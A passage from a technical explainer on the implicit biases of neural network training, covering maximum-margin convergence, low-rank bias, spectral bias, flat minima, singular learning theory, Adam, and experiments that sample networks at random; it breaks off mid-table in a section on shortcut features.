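The starting point can be anything, unlike in regression, because the growing weights eventually swamp it.

With a "yes" example at (1, 1) and a "no" example at (−4, 0), each example pulls the weights along its input (sign-flipped for the "no") with a strength of e^(−score). At the start both strengths are equal, and the total pull is (1, 1) + (4, 0) = (5, 1), which mostly reflects the distant example. When the weights reach (3, 3), the scores are 6 and 12, so the nearer example's pull has about 400 times the strength of the other's. After that, almost every step is along (1, 1), which is the maximum-margin direction here. In general, only the examples closest to the boundary determine the final direction.

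The weights' direction converges extremely slowly. If training time means the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights in this example are about 5° away from the final direction at time 1,000, 2.6° away at a million and 1.3° away at a trillion. The loss falls in proportion to 1/time. The margin keeps improving after the classifier gets every training example right, and Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training often helps.

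Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the score, and fails for losses that fall more slowly. They also extended it to linear networks of any depth.

For ReLU networks the conclusion is weaker. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes theorems for networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. This excludes networks with shortcuts between layers and most networks with biases. Once the loss is low enough, gradient descent with tiny steps converges towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. A direction can satisfy these conditions without giving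 even a local minimum, just as a curve can have zero slope at a point that is not a minimum.

If training did find the smallest weights, the theorem of Savarese and colleagues in the previous section would imply that a network with one input and one hidden layer learns a function whose slope changes little in total. So gradient descent on a classifier has some tendency towards the functions that weight decay favors, but it isn't guaranteed to find the simplest one.

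### Depth and low rank

Two models that can represent exactly the same functions can still have different implicit biases. In the regression example, suppose we replace each weight wj with uj² − vj² and train the u's and v's, starting them all at a small number α. The model is still linear in its inputs and can have any w1 and w2. But the slope of the loss with respect to uj is proportional to uj, so each uj² grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its input. The second input is twice as large as the first, so u2² grows at twice the rate of u1². With α = 0.001, w1 is only about 0.0016 when w2 reaches 2.5 and the model fits the example.

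The result is almost exactly (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights (the L1 norm). With a very large α, training ends at (1, 2) instead. Vardi reports the general theorem that this model's implicit bias moves from the L1 norm to the L2 norm as α grows.

Something similar happens to matrices. In matrix completion, the task is to fill in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings that viewers would give to films they haven't seen. A deep matrix factorization writes the table as a product of N matrices and trains all of them by gradient descent on the known entries. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how fast each singular value σ of the product changes:

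rate of change of σ = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · (pull from the data).

The pull measures how much the loss would fall if that direction were stretched further. The equation assumes infinitely small steps and starting matrices that are balanced against one another. The matrices are approximately balanced when all the weights start near zero. The next table gives the factor N·σ^(2 − 2/N) for a small and a larger singular value.

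| Layers | Factor at σ = 0.01 | Factor at σ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 3 | 464 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 4 | 1,000 |

With two or more layers, a singular value near zero barely moves until it passes a threshold, then grows quickly. The directions with the strongest gradient pass the threshold first and may fit the data before the others grow. When they do, the product of the layers has a few large singular values and many tiny ones, so it is effectively low-rank. In experiments on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, factorizations with three or four layers reconstructed missing entries much better than two-layer ones when few entries were known.

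The low-rank tendency resembles the effect of a penalty, but researchers have disagreed about whether it is equivalent to one. In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, with small steps and a start near zero, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They proved this for the special case in which the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them doesn't matter. Arora and colleagues proved the same statement for any number of layers in that special case, but their experiments showed that depth makes a difference in general, so the special case was poor evidence for the conjecture. Training reached the smallest nuclear norm when enough matrix entries were known, but with fewer entries it found solutions with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm.

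Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found a two-by-two example that rules out every norm at once. Three entries are known, and x is missing:

| | |
|---|---|
| x | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The common matrix norms are smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. The determinant of the completed matrix is −1 for every x, so the product of the singular values is always 1. As x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, which brings the matrix closer to rank one. Moving towards rank one therefore increases the norm.

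Which one wins depends on the sign of the determinant at the start. By the equation above, a singular value slows to a stop as it approaches zero, so it can't cross zero and the determinant can't change sign. If the determinant starts positive, as it does half the time with the usual random starts, then x times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries. Training drives that product towards 1, so x has to go to infinity as the bottom-right entry approaches its target of 0. When that entry is 0.01, x is about 100 or more.

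In this example, the loss approaches zero while every norm goes to infinity and the effective rank falls towards one. The theorem does not cover initializations with a negative determinant. The result is robust to small changes in the data. If the bottom-right target is slightly different from zero, x must still become large, though no longer infinite.

Razin and Cohen conclude that rank describes the bias better than any norm does, and later work supports them. According to Vardi, training from infinitely small initial weights is equivalent to a procedure that raises the rank one step at a time until it fits the data. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) extends the low-rank tendency to tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions and correspond to a type of nonlinear network.

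The dispute over norms is largely settled for products of matrices, but that answer doesn't extend to most networks in use. Vardi cites a proof that gradient descent on the squared error does not favor low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small datasets. Even for a single ReLU unit starting at zero, no penalty on the weights exactly describes which solution gradient descent reaches, although the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

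### Spectral bias

Other results describe the order in which a network learns the parts of a function. They rely on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. For each pair of inputs x and x′, the kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on x and x′ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other.

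As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, under a suitable scaling of the weights, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays constant throughout training. With squared error and tiny steps, the errors on the training examples then follow a linear equation:

rate of change of the errors = −K · errors.

Because K is constant, its eigenvectors are patterns of error that keep their shape during training and only shrink. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. Suppose two similar training inputs have K = 1 between each and itself and K = 0.8 between them. The pattern in which both errors are equal has eigenvalue 1.8, and the pattern in which they are opposite has eigenvalue 0.2. At time 2, only 3% of the shared error is left, but 67% of the difference between the errors remains. A step on either input moves both outputs in the same direction,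 so the network learns what similar inputs have in common much sooner than it learns to tell them apart.

For the standard architectures, the patterns with large eigenvalues are smooth, and those with small ones change rapidly from one input to the next. Gradient descent therefore learns smooth patterns first, which is called spectral bias. In a shallow ReLU network that has biases and is trained on inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalue is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times as many cycles takes about a hundred times as long to learn. Among the labelings of the numbers 0 to 999 in the first section, the odd-even labeling would be learned last, despite its short description.

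Spectral bias matters most if training stops early, since the error in every pattern with a positive eigenvalue eventually reaches zero. Once it does, the minimum-norm theorem describes which function the network has learned. The infinitely wide network is a linear model whose features are its gradients at initialization, so training moves the weights as little as possible to fit the data. The learned function is smooth between the data points for the same reason that the network learns smooth patterns first.

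The main weakness of the theory is that it assumes a fixed kernel. Real networks change their internal features during training, and Vardi argues that this seems crucial to their success. The order of learning also depends on the architecture, because a network with a different kernel would have different eigenvalues. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) studies how a training step on one example changes a finite network's output on another, and argues that this can also explain why such networks learn structured mappings faster. Here, simplicity means a short description rather than a low frequency.

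### Noise and flat minima

The results so far concern gradient descent with no noise, or noise that makes no difference to where it ends up. Persistent noise can move the weights even after the network fits its data perfectly. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, summarize the theory, which Guy Blanc and colleagues started and Alex Damian and colleagues extended. Suppose that training uses the squared error and adds fresh random noise to each target at every step. Among the solutions that fit the original targets, training is then stable only where it can't lower

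R = Σ ‖∇f(xi)‖²

any further by a small move to another solution. Here ∇f(xi) is the gradient of the network's output on training input i with respect to the weights. A small R means that the training outputs change little when someone disturbs the weights slightly.

The smallest example has two weights, u and v, whose product should equal 1. The perfect solutions form a curve that includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25). At each of them, the loss rises steeply across the curve and is flat along it. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, and the flat directions make up its null space. When noise pushes the weights off the curve, the gradient pushes them back, but it doesn't oppose movement along the curve, so even a tiny systematic drift in that direction adds up.

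There is such a drift. If the current error, including the noise, is r, a gradient step with learning rate η adds η·r·v to u and η·r·u to v. Multiplying out the squares gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (u² − v²).

The error enters only as a square, so each noisy step shrinks the imbalance between the two weights, whether the noise is positive or negative. With a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the imbalance halves roughly every 7,000 steps, and the weights move along the curve towards (1, 1). Without noise, r goes to zero and the weights stop where they first reach the curve. In this example R = u² + v², which falls from 16.06 at (4, 0.25) to 2, its minimum on the curve, at (1, 1).

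The theorem applies only if the noise doesn't fade away. With squared error, the noise from small random batches vanishes at a perfect fit, because the gradient of every example is zero there. The theorem therefore doesn't explain what ordinary batch noise does at such a point. For bootstrapped targets, the regularizer also gains an extra term, which changes its effect in value learning.

Minimizing R doesn't change the function in the product example, because u·v is 1 everywhere on the curve. It can change the function in other models, such as the regression model with weights uj² − vj². For given values of w1 and w2, the smallest possible R in that model is 4·(|w1| + 4·|w2|). The second weight counts four times as much because its input is twice as large. Among the perfect fits, (5, 0) has the lowest value, so training with label noise leads to the opposite solution from training without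 noise from a tiny start. Both solutions use only one input, but they predict 10 and 2.5 for the new case.

This is part of a longer argument about flat minima, solutions around which the loss rises slowly in every direction. Many researchers believe that flat minima generalize better, and gradient descent favors them because it can't settle where the curvature in some direction is more than 2 divided by the learning rate. There, each step overshoots by more than the last. In the product example with loss ½(u·v − 1)², the curvature across the curve is u² + v², so a learning rate of 0.2 rules out (4, 0.25) but allows (1, 1). Larger networks often get close to this limit. Vardi describes experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in which the curvature rose during training until it reached the limit, then hovered around it.

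The product example also counts against the idea, since its sharp and flat solutions are the same function and must generalize equally well. Zhang and colleagues add that in a linear model, all perfect solutions have the same curvature. In the regression example, the curvature is 5 along (1, 2) and zero at right angles to that direction, whether the weights are (1, 2) or (5, 0), so flatness can't explain a preference for one over the other.

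Flatness is relevant when it implies something about the function. For example, Vardi cites a theorem showing that in ReLU networks with one input, solutions stable at a large learning rate have a limited total change of slope, with some regions weighted more than others, which makes them simple in the sense of low frequency. Experiments by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that flatness can accompany better performance on test data like the training data, but may be unrelated, or even negatively related, to performance on data of a different kind. Flatness alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a simple function.

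### Volume and the free energy

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, replaces curvature with the volume of near-optimal weights around a solution. As the tolerance ε for extra loss shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^LLC, where LLC is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w² in a single direction, the allowed range of w is proportional to √ε, so that direction adds ½ to the coefficient. A loss of w⁴ adds only ¼, and a direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing.

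The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids the objection from the product example. Every point on the curve u·v = 1 has an LLC of ½, because the loss is quadratic across the curve and constant along it. Sharper points have less low-loss volume around them, but as the loss threshold is lowered, that volume shrinks at the same rate at every point.

The LLC matters because of its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, the prior, and multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−n·loss) after seeing n examples, where the loss is the average per example. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Around a given solution, only weights whose extra loss is less than about 1/n keep a substantial probability. Their volume is about n^(−LLC), so the total probability of the region is proportional to

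e^(−n·loss) · n^(−LLC).

The negative logarithm of this expression is the free energy:

free energy ≈ n·loss + LLC·log n.

The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give the full formula, including smaller terms for the region's shape and the prior, and extend it to policies.

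The first term grows much faster than the second, so simplicity matters most when there is little data. Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.1 lower than a simple one and an LLC that is 5 higher. The complex solution overtakes the simple one when its advantage in loss, 0.1·n, equals its disadvantage in volume, 5·log n. In general, the condition is

n / log n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss),

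which is 50 here, and the solution is about 280 examples (using natural logarithms). With 100 examples, the formula makes the simple solution about 450,000 times as probable as the complex one. With 1,000, the complex solution wins by a factor of more than 10²⁸. So a small change in the amount of data around the critical point can move nearly all the probability from one solution to another. If the difference in loss is only 0.05, the switch comes at about 650 examples. The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, as a constant difference of 3 in the neglected terms would move the first switch from 280 to about 320.

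This argument for a simplicity bias is precise, but it concerns a learner that considers all possible weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path through them, and n is the number of examples, not training steps. Elliott and colleagues note that experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but they describe its connection with the stages seen in gradient descent as conjectural.

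### Adam favors different solutions

Nearly all the theorems above assume plain gradient descent or the same method with noise added. Adam instead divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Without the averaging over past steps, this becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide between up and down. In the regression example, both weights then rise together from zero until they reach (1.67, 1.67), the perfect fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. The four training methods now give four different answers from the same training example:

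| Training method | Final weights w1, w2 | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 1, 2 | 4 |
| Gradient descent on uj² − vj², tiny start | 0, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient descent on uj² − vj², noisy targets | 5, 0 | 10 |
| Sign descent from zero | 1.67, 1.67 | 5 |

For linear classifiers, Adam likewise converges to a maximum-margin classifier, but with a limit on the largest weight instead of the sum of squared weights. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied Adam in networks with a hidden layer. Their artificial data has two useful inputs. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A straight vertical boundary separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster.

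They proved that gradient descent with tiny steps turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, so the network learns a straight boundary and ignores the second input. Under sign descent, some units turn diagonally up and others diagonally down, and the boundary bends. This happens because the gradient for the second input is small but not zero, and sign descent takes a full-sized step for any nonzero gradient. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed outgoing weights. In experiments with 5,000 examples, a standard loss and the full version of Adam, the boundaries had the same shapes as in the proof, but Adam's test accuracy was only about 0.3 percentage points higher.

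The difference was much larger when a simple feature was misleading. In one experiment, networks had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, and a small patch in the corner was red for zeros and green for the others. When the researchers swapped the colors in the test images, a network trained with Adam still got 86% right, compared with 66.6% for one trained with stochastic gradient descent (the version that uses random batches). The Adam network agreed with a purely linear classifier on 84% of test images, compared with 95.5% for the other network, so its function was less simple by that measure.

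Vasudeva and colleagues found the same pattern on a harder task, where each image combined a digit with a picture of a car or truck. The digit was easier to learn but matched the label in only 95% of training images, while the vehicle always matched. On the group of test images with the lowest accuracy, networks trained with Adam got 14% right and those trained with stochastic gradient descent got less than 1% right. Both relied heavily on the digit, so Adam weakens the simplicity bias without removing it.

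Vasudeva and colleagues point out that a preference for simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data, and cite work in which gradient descent generalized better than Adam on an image-like dataset. They leave open how weight decay, which language model training usually combines with Adam, changes the comparison.

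## Experiments that sample networks at random

The theorems on gradient descent describe the path from the starting weights to the final ones, but that path might not matter much. If simple functions are common enough among all possible settings of the weights, almost any method of finding a good fit will find a simple one. To test this idea, researchers draw the weights at random and record which functions the untrained networks compute. The probability that a randomly drawn network computes a given function is the network's prior over functions.

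Such a prior favors some functions over others even for a single unit. Suppose the unit has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive, where w1, w2 and b are each +1 or −1. With three of the eight settings of w1, w2 and b, the unit answers "no" to every input. The other five settings each give a different function, and ten of the 16 possible functions never appear.

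### How often each function appears

Mingard and colleagues measured the prior over the functions of seven yes/no inputs described in the first section. Their network had 10 layers of 40 units each. They drew its weights from a Gaussian distribution 10⁸ times, and each time recorded its answers to all 128 possible inputs as a string of zeros and ones. The network can produce all 2¹²⁸ strings (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). If the strings were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10⁸ draws would be less than one in 10²².

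Some functions appeared repeatedly. The researchers estimated each function's description length K with Lempel-Ziv compression and found that the function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), halving with each extra bit. Other measures of descriptive complexity gave similar results.

The rate of this fall matters because the number of functions with description length K grows as 2^K. With a prior of 2^(−K), the two exponentials cancel:

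2^K functions × probability 2^(−K) each ≈ the same total for every K.

The measured totals were indeed nearly flat. With a slightly weaker bias, they would rise with complexity. If each function's probability fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of 100 bits would together be about 65,000 times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

A large spread σw in the initial weights can weaken the bias toward simple functions in networks that use tanh, a nonlinearity that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer, until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. At σw = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random draws nearly always produced one. In ReLU networks the spread makes little difference, because scaling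 up a layer mostly just scales up its output.

Mingard and colleagues then trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts. With σw = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target. With σw = 8, the networks usually found functions more complex than the target, and they made many more errors on the other 64 inputs when the target was simple.

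Another test discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data got steadily worse as the limit rose. The σw = 1 network's performance hardly changed once the limit passed the target's complexity, because the network rarely found more complex functions. Its prior kept complexity low, as a restricted hypothesis class does in the traditional theory.

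### Predicting what training finds

If training amounted to drawing weights until a network fits the data, the prior would predict its results. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m independently drawn examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. So the predicted probability of ending at complexity K is proportional to

(total prior probability at K) × (1 − ε)^m,

where Mingard and colleagues averaged the second factor over the five functions of that complexity with the fewest errors. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs keeps 43% of its prior weight after 8 examples but only 0.1% after 64. As the data grow, functions that are simple but wrong drop out.

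This calculation assumes nothing about gradient descent, yet it reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks learned, for both values of σw and for targets of different complexity. Training with gradient descent did not make up for the σw = 8 network's poor prior.

### The referees' objection

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the set-up "extremely unrealistic" and argued that the title, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, should have named the small network and its seven inputs. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from the Ising model, which is much simpler than any real magnet. They argued that even their small system poses the full puzzle of why networks don't overfit, because so many functions fit half the inputs. They also reported similar behavior for infinitely wide networks and for a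 larger system with 128 yes/no inputs. Two other referees recommended publication, one only after the researchers explained what their work added to the existing theory of infinitely wide networks.

Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks with layers 200 units wide on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR10, until the networks fitted every label. Test error rose with σw and with depth. Among 20,000 random draws of a ten-layer network, complex functions were far more common at σw = 2 than at σw = 1. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, the network with the stronger simplicity bias lost much of its advantage, as it had on complex targets in the small system.

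For images, the researchers measured complexity differently, using the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely decision boundaries lie around the data and is closer to sensitivity than to description length. The systems were also too large to calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the data, so the researchers couldn't predict the results of training from the prior. The image experiments do show that a weaker simplicity bias goes with worse generalization in larger networks. But the evidence for the 2^(−K) law and the exact cancellation still comes from the yes/no functions, so the referee's complaint about the title seems fair on that point.

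### Guess and check

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared gradient descent with random sampling. Its "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training image correctly. The tasks had two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images, with between 2 and 32 training examples. The network was a LeNet, a small convolutional design with over 10,000 weights, which can fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong.

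The networks found by guessing did about as well on test images as those trained by stochastic gradient descent. The researchers therefore proposed the volume hypothesis, that among solutions that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more of the weight space than those that generalize badly. If this is right, any method that fits the data would probably find a solution that generalizes well, even with no implicit bias of its own.

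Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses. They normalized the weights before calculating the loss, because larger weights can lower a classifier's loss without changing its answers. They acknowledge that without this grouping, gradient descent would do much better than guessing, which mostly finds solutions with a higher loss. But gradient descent may find better functions by reaching a lower normalized loss, in which case the grouping removes the effect that the experiment was meant to detect.

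Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, which is that gradient descent's score depends on the scale of the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. Starting from weights between −1 and 1, gradient descent scored 83.6% on test images and guess and check scored 82.8%. Weights this large make the network's outputs large, so the loss is tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly, and training nearly stops with the decision boundary still close to those images. From smaller, standard starting weights, gradient descent scored 96.3%. Guess and check scored about the same at either scale.

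When Peleg and Hein used the guessed networks as starting points for gradient descent, almost all of them improved. So the best functions occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and gradient descent is biased towards them. The architecture still matters a lot, since random networks that fit 16 images score 82.8%, compared with 50% for chance and 96.3% for a well-trained network.

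In the tanh experiments of Mingard and colleagues, raising σw changes both the prior and where training starts, so the starting scale may also have affected the results. But the prior predicted the trained networks' results at both settings, which suggests that it was the main cause.

Wider networks were more accurate when trained, but guessing gave about the same accuracy at every width, so the benefit of width came from gradient descent. The trained networks' margins, the relevant quantity under the maximum-margin theorem, also grew with width. Deeper networks did worse under guessing and worse or no better under training. Random deep networks also fitted the training labels less often, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their largest training set had 32 images.

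There are some theorems about guessing as well. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) bounds the error of guess and check using p, the probability that a random network fits the training set. Finding a fit takes about 1/p guesses, so the method in effect searches a class of about 1/p functions. With n examples, the error should then be at most roughly

ln(1/p) / n.

If random networks fit 1,000 yes/no labels with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, the bound on the error is about 12%. If they did no better than coin flips, the probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be 69%, which is useless. This bound is a version of the Occam bound from the first section, with the weights P(h) taken from the network's own prior.

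Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for the matrix factorizations of the previous section, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. They believe this is the first proven case of guessing doing worse than gradient descent. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw on images. Perhaps the extra layers favor low rank, which helps in matrix completion but may not help with a handful of digit images.

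### Counting the solutions

Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. Coin flips match 32 yes/no labels about once in four billion tries, and random answers match 600 labels from ten classes once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Two later studies instead estimated the volumes with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy.

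Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that measuring volume becomes counting. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore about 10^22,866 settings. The density of states g(A, Q) is the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. The algorithm estimates it with a random walk:

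1. Start from any setting, with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and accept the move with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which is about 2.7 at first, and record the visit.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and clear the record. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

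If one pair has a thousand times as many settings as another and the estimates are right, the walk accepts every move from the common pair to the rare one, but only one in a thousand moves back. This cancels the difference in numbers, so equal visits to the two pairs suggest that the estimates are correct. The walk can therefore reach settings too rare to find by guessing. To save time, the researchers covered only the highest training accuracies and a limited range of test accuracies, and split the range among several walks that exchanged settings. Even so, the longest run took 27 days.

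Among the settings that fit every training image, the counts peak sharply at one test accuracy, which is where a random interpolating solution would almost certainly land. On MNIST with the base network, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Random interpolating solution | Gradient descent on all images at once | Gradient descent on small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
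| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's lead on all images fell from 30.2 points at 30 examples to 13.5 at 600. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network, and repeated everything on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. In all six combinations of network and dataset, the lead at 600 examples was less than half the lead at 30, though it didn't always fall steadily. With the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6.

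Measuring gradient descent's lead in percentage points overstates the convergence, because some narrowing is expected as both methods improve with more data and approach 100% accuracy. In the table, random solutions make 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

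### Data size or network size

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, had judged random solutions more favorably. They used continuous weights, which they treated like the positions of atoms, and treated the loss as the energy. The entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of weight space. For each level of training loss, they found the test performance with the highest entropy and compared it with the average result of stochastic gradient descent. The high-entropy solutions did better or about as well on all four types of task. They suggest this is because a network needs few of its units to compute a simple function, which leaves the others free to vary.

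Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data, and describe the experiments of Yang and colleagues as having many samples. That doesn't fit the details very well. Yang and colleagues used 250 training images for MNIST, and only 40 points for a task of separating two spirals, yet random solutions won both times. With 300 images, the binary networks still did much better when trained. The number of weights per training example seems to fit the results better:

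| Experiment | Weights | Training examples | Weights per example | Better on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, digits | 362 | 250 | 1.4 | Random |
| Yang and colleagues, two spirals | 116 | 40 | 3 | Random |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR10 | 43,604 | 2,500 | 17 | Random |
| Yang and colleagues, polymer properties | 38,501 | 449 | 86 | Random, slightly, or equal |
| Pakman and colleagues, digits | 75,958 | 600 | 127 | Gradient descent |
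| Pakman and colleagues, digits | 75,958 | 30 | 2,532 | Gradient descent |
| Yang and colleagues, spiral regression | over 1 million | 250 | over 4,000 | About equal |

Chiang and colleagues' LeNets had hundreds of weights per image. Yang and colleagues also found that the advantage of random solutions shrank as they widened their networks, and disappeared at a width of 1,000. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps gradient descent more than random sampling. The pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, optimizers and types of weights. If it holds, random sampling competes best in barely overparameterized networks, where generalization is less puzzling.

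High-entropy solutions can be complex by some measures. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared them with networks trained by AdamW (Adam with weight decay) on modular arithmetic. After both had memorized some new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%. But the high-entropy networks' weight matrices had a higher effective rank, so the more robust networks were more complex by that measure.

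The experiments with binary weights leave several questions open. Every setting of the weights has the same norm, so the experiments can't show how small weights affect the comparison. The training used Adam with a method designed for binary weights, and its bias may differ from that of ordinary gradient descent. Six hundred images is only 1% of the MNIST training set, and three sizes are too few to tell whether gradient descent's lead would vanish or level off with more data. These studies also measured test accuracy, not the complexity of the functions, so they support a simplicity bias only indirectly.

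### The volume around a trained language model

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume around one trained solution but cannot compare all solutions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. They estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 that a randomly drawn network would give nearly the same predictions as the trained one, within a KL divergence of 0.01 (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). The method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true probability may be higher.

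The volume hypothesis depends on how the volumes of competing solutions compare, so a tiny probability of sampling a solution at random is not evidence against it. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that overfit and generalize badly have smaller volumes around them than networks that generalize well, as the hypothesis predicts. But they think its strongest form, in which training samples networks exactly as a Bayesian learner would, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version in which volume determines which broad region training ends up in, while the optimizer's own biases affect where it ends up within that region.

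All of these experiments use supervised learning, including the one with the language model, which learned to predict text. A similar experiment in reinforcement learning would draw random policies and keep those that reach a given return. In the three-by-three grid from the first section, there are 65,536 policies that pick one fixed move on each of the eight squares without the coin. Of these, 1,536 reach the coin in four moves, with 256 for each of the six shortest routes. A uniform draw from these policies would therefore make the six routes equally likely, but randomly drawn networks might well produce "right, right, up, up" more often than a zigzag. Even if an experiment measured such a bias, it would predict the result of training less directly than it does for fixed labels, because the agent's data depend on its policy.

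## Training experiments with labelled data

Random sampling shows which functions are common among networks, but not which one a network learns in training when a simple rule and a complex rule both fit the data. Researchers test this by building datasets that both rules fit.

Networks tend to learn simpler rules first. Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained by gradient descent first learn roughly the same function as a linear classifier, then add more complex parts. According to Paren, the linear part remains until the end of training.

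This order matters because the loss may be close to zero before the network learns the complex rule. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or a truck, so that either half of the image was enough to determine the label. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the effective degree described in the first section, repeated the test with a small image transformer. It classified 99.85% of ordinary test images correctly. When they randomized the digits, its accuracy fell to 48.05%, about chance, but randomizing the vehicles did not change its accuracy, so the network was using only the digits.

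### The cost of a shortcut in bits

Ignoring the harder feature doesn't hurt a network's training performance as long as the easier one always predicts the correct label. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the easier feature is sometimes wrong. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. In one version of the task, the digit's color matched the label in 75% of images, and its shape matched the label in all of them.

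They treat learning as a compression problem. Suppose that someone already has the images and we want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. We can send a rule, followed by whatever extra information the rule leaves out. With N training examples, the total is

bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule.

Encoding a label takes log₂(1/q) bits if the rule gives it probability q. With the rule "the color is right with probability 0.75", the average is 0.81 bits per label. The shape rule predicts every label with certainty, so it takes 0 bits per label. Suppose, for illustration, that the color rule takes 20 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,000. We could also memorize the labels by listing them without a rule, which takes one bit per label.

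| Training examples | List the labels | Color rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 61 | 2,000 |
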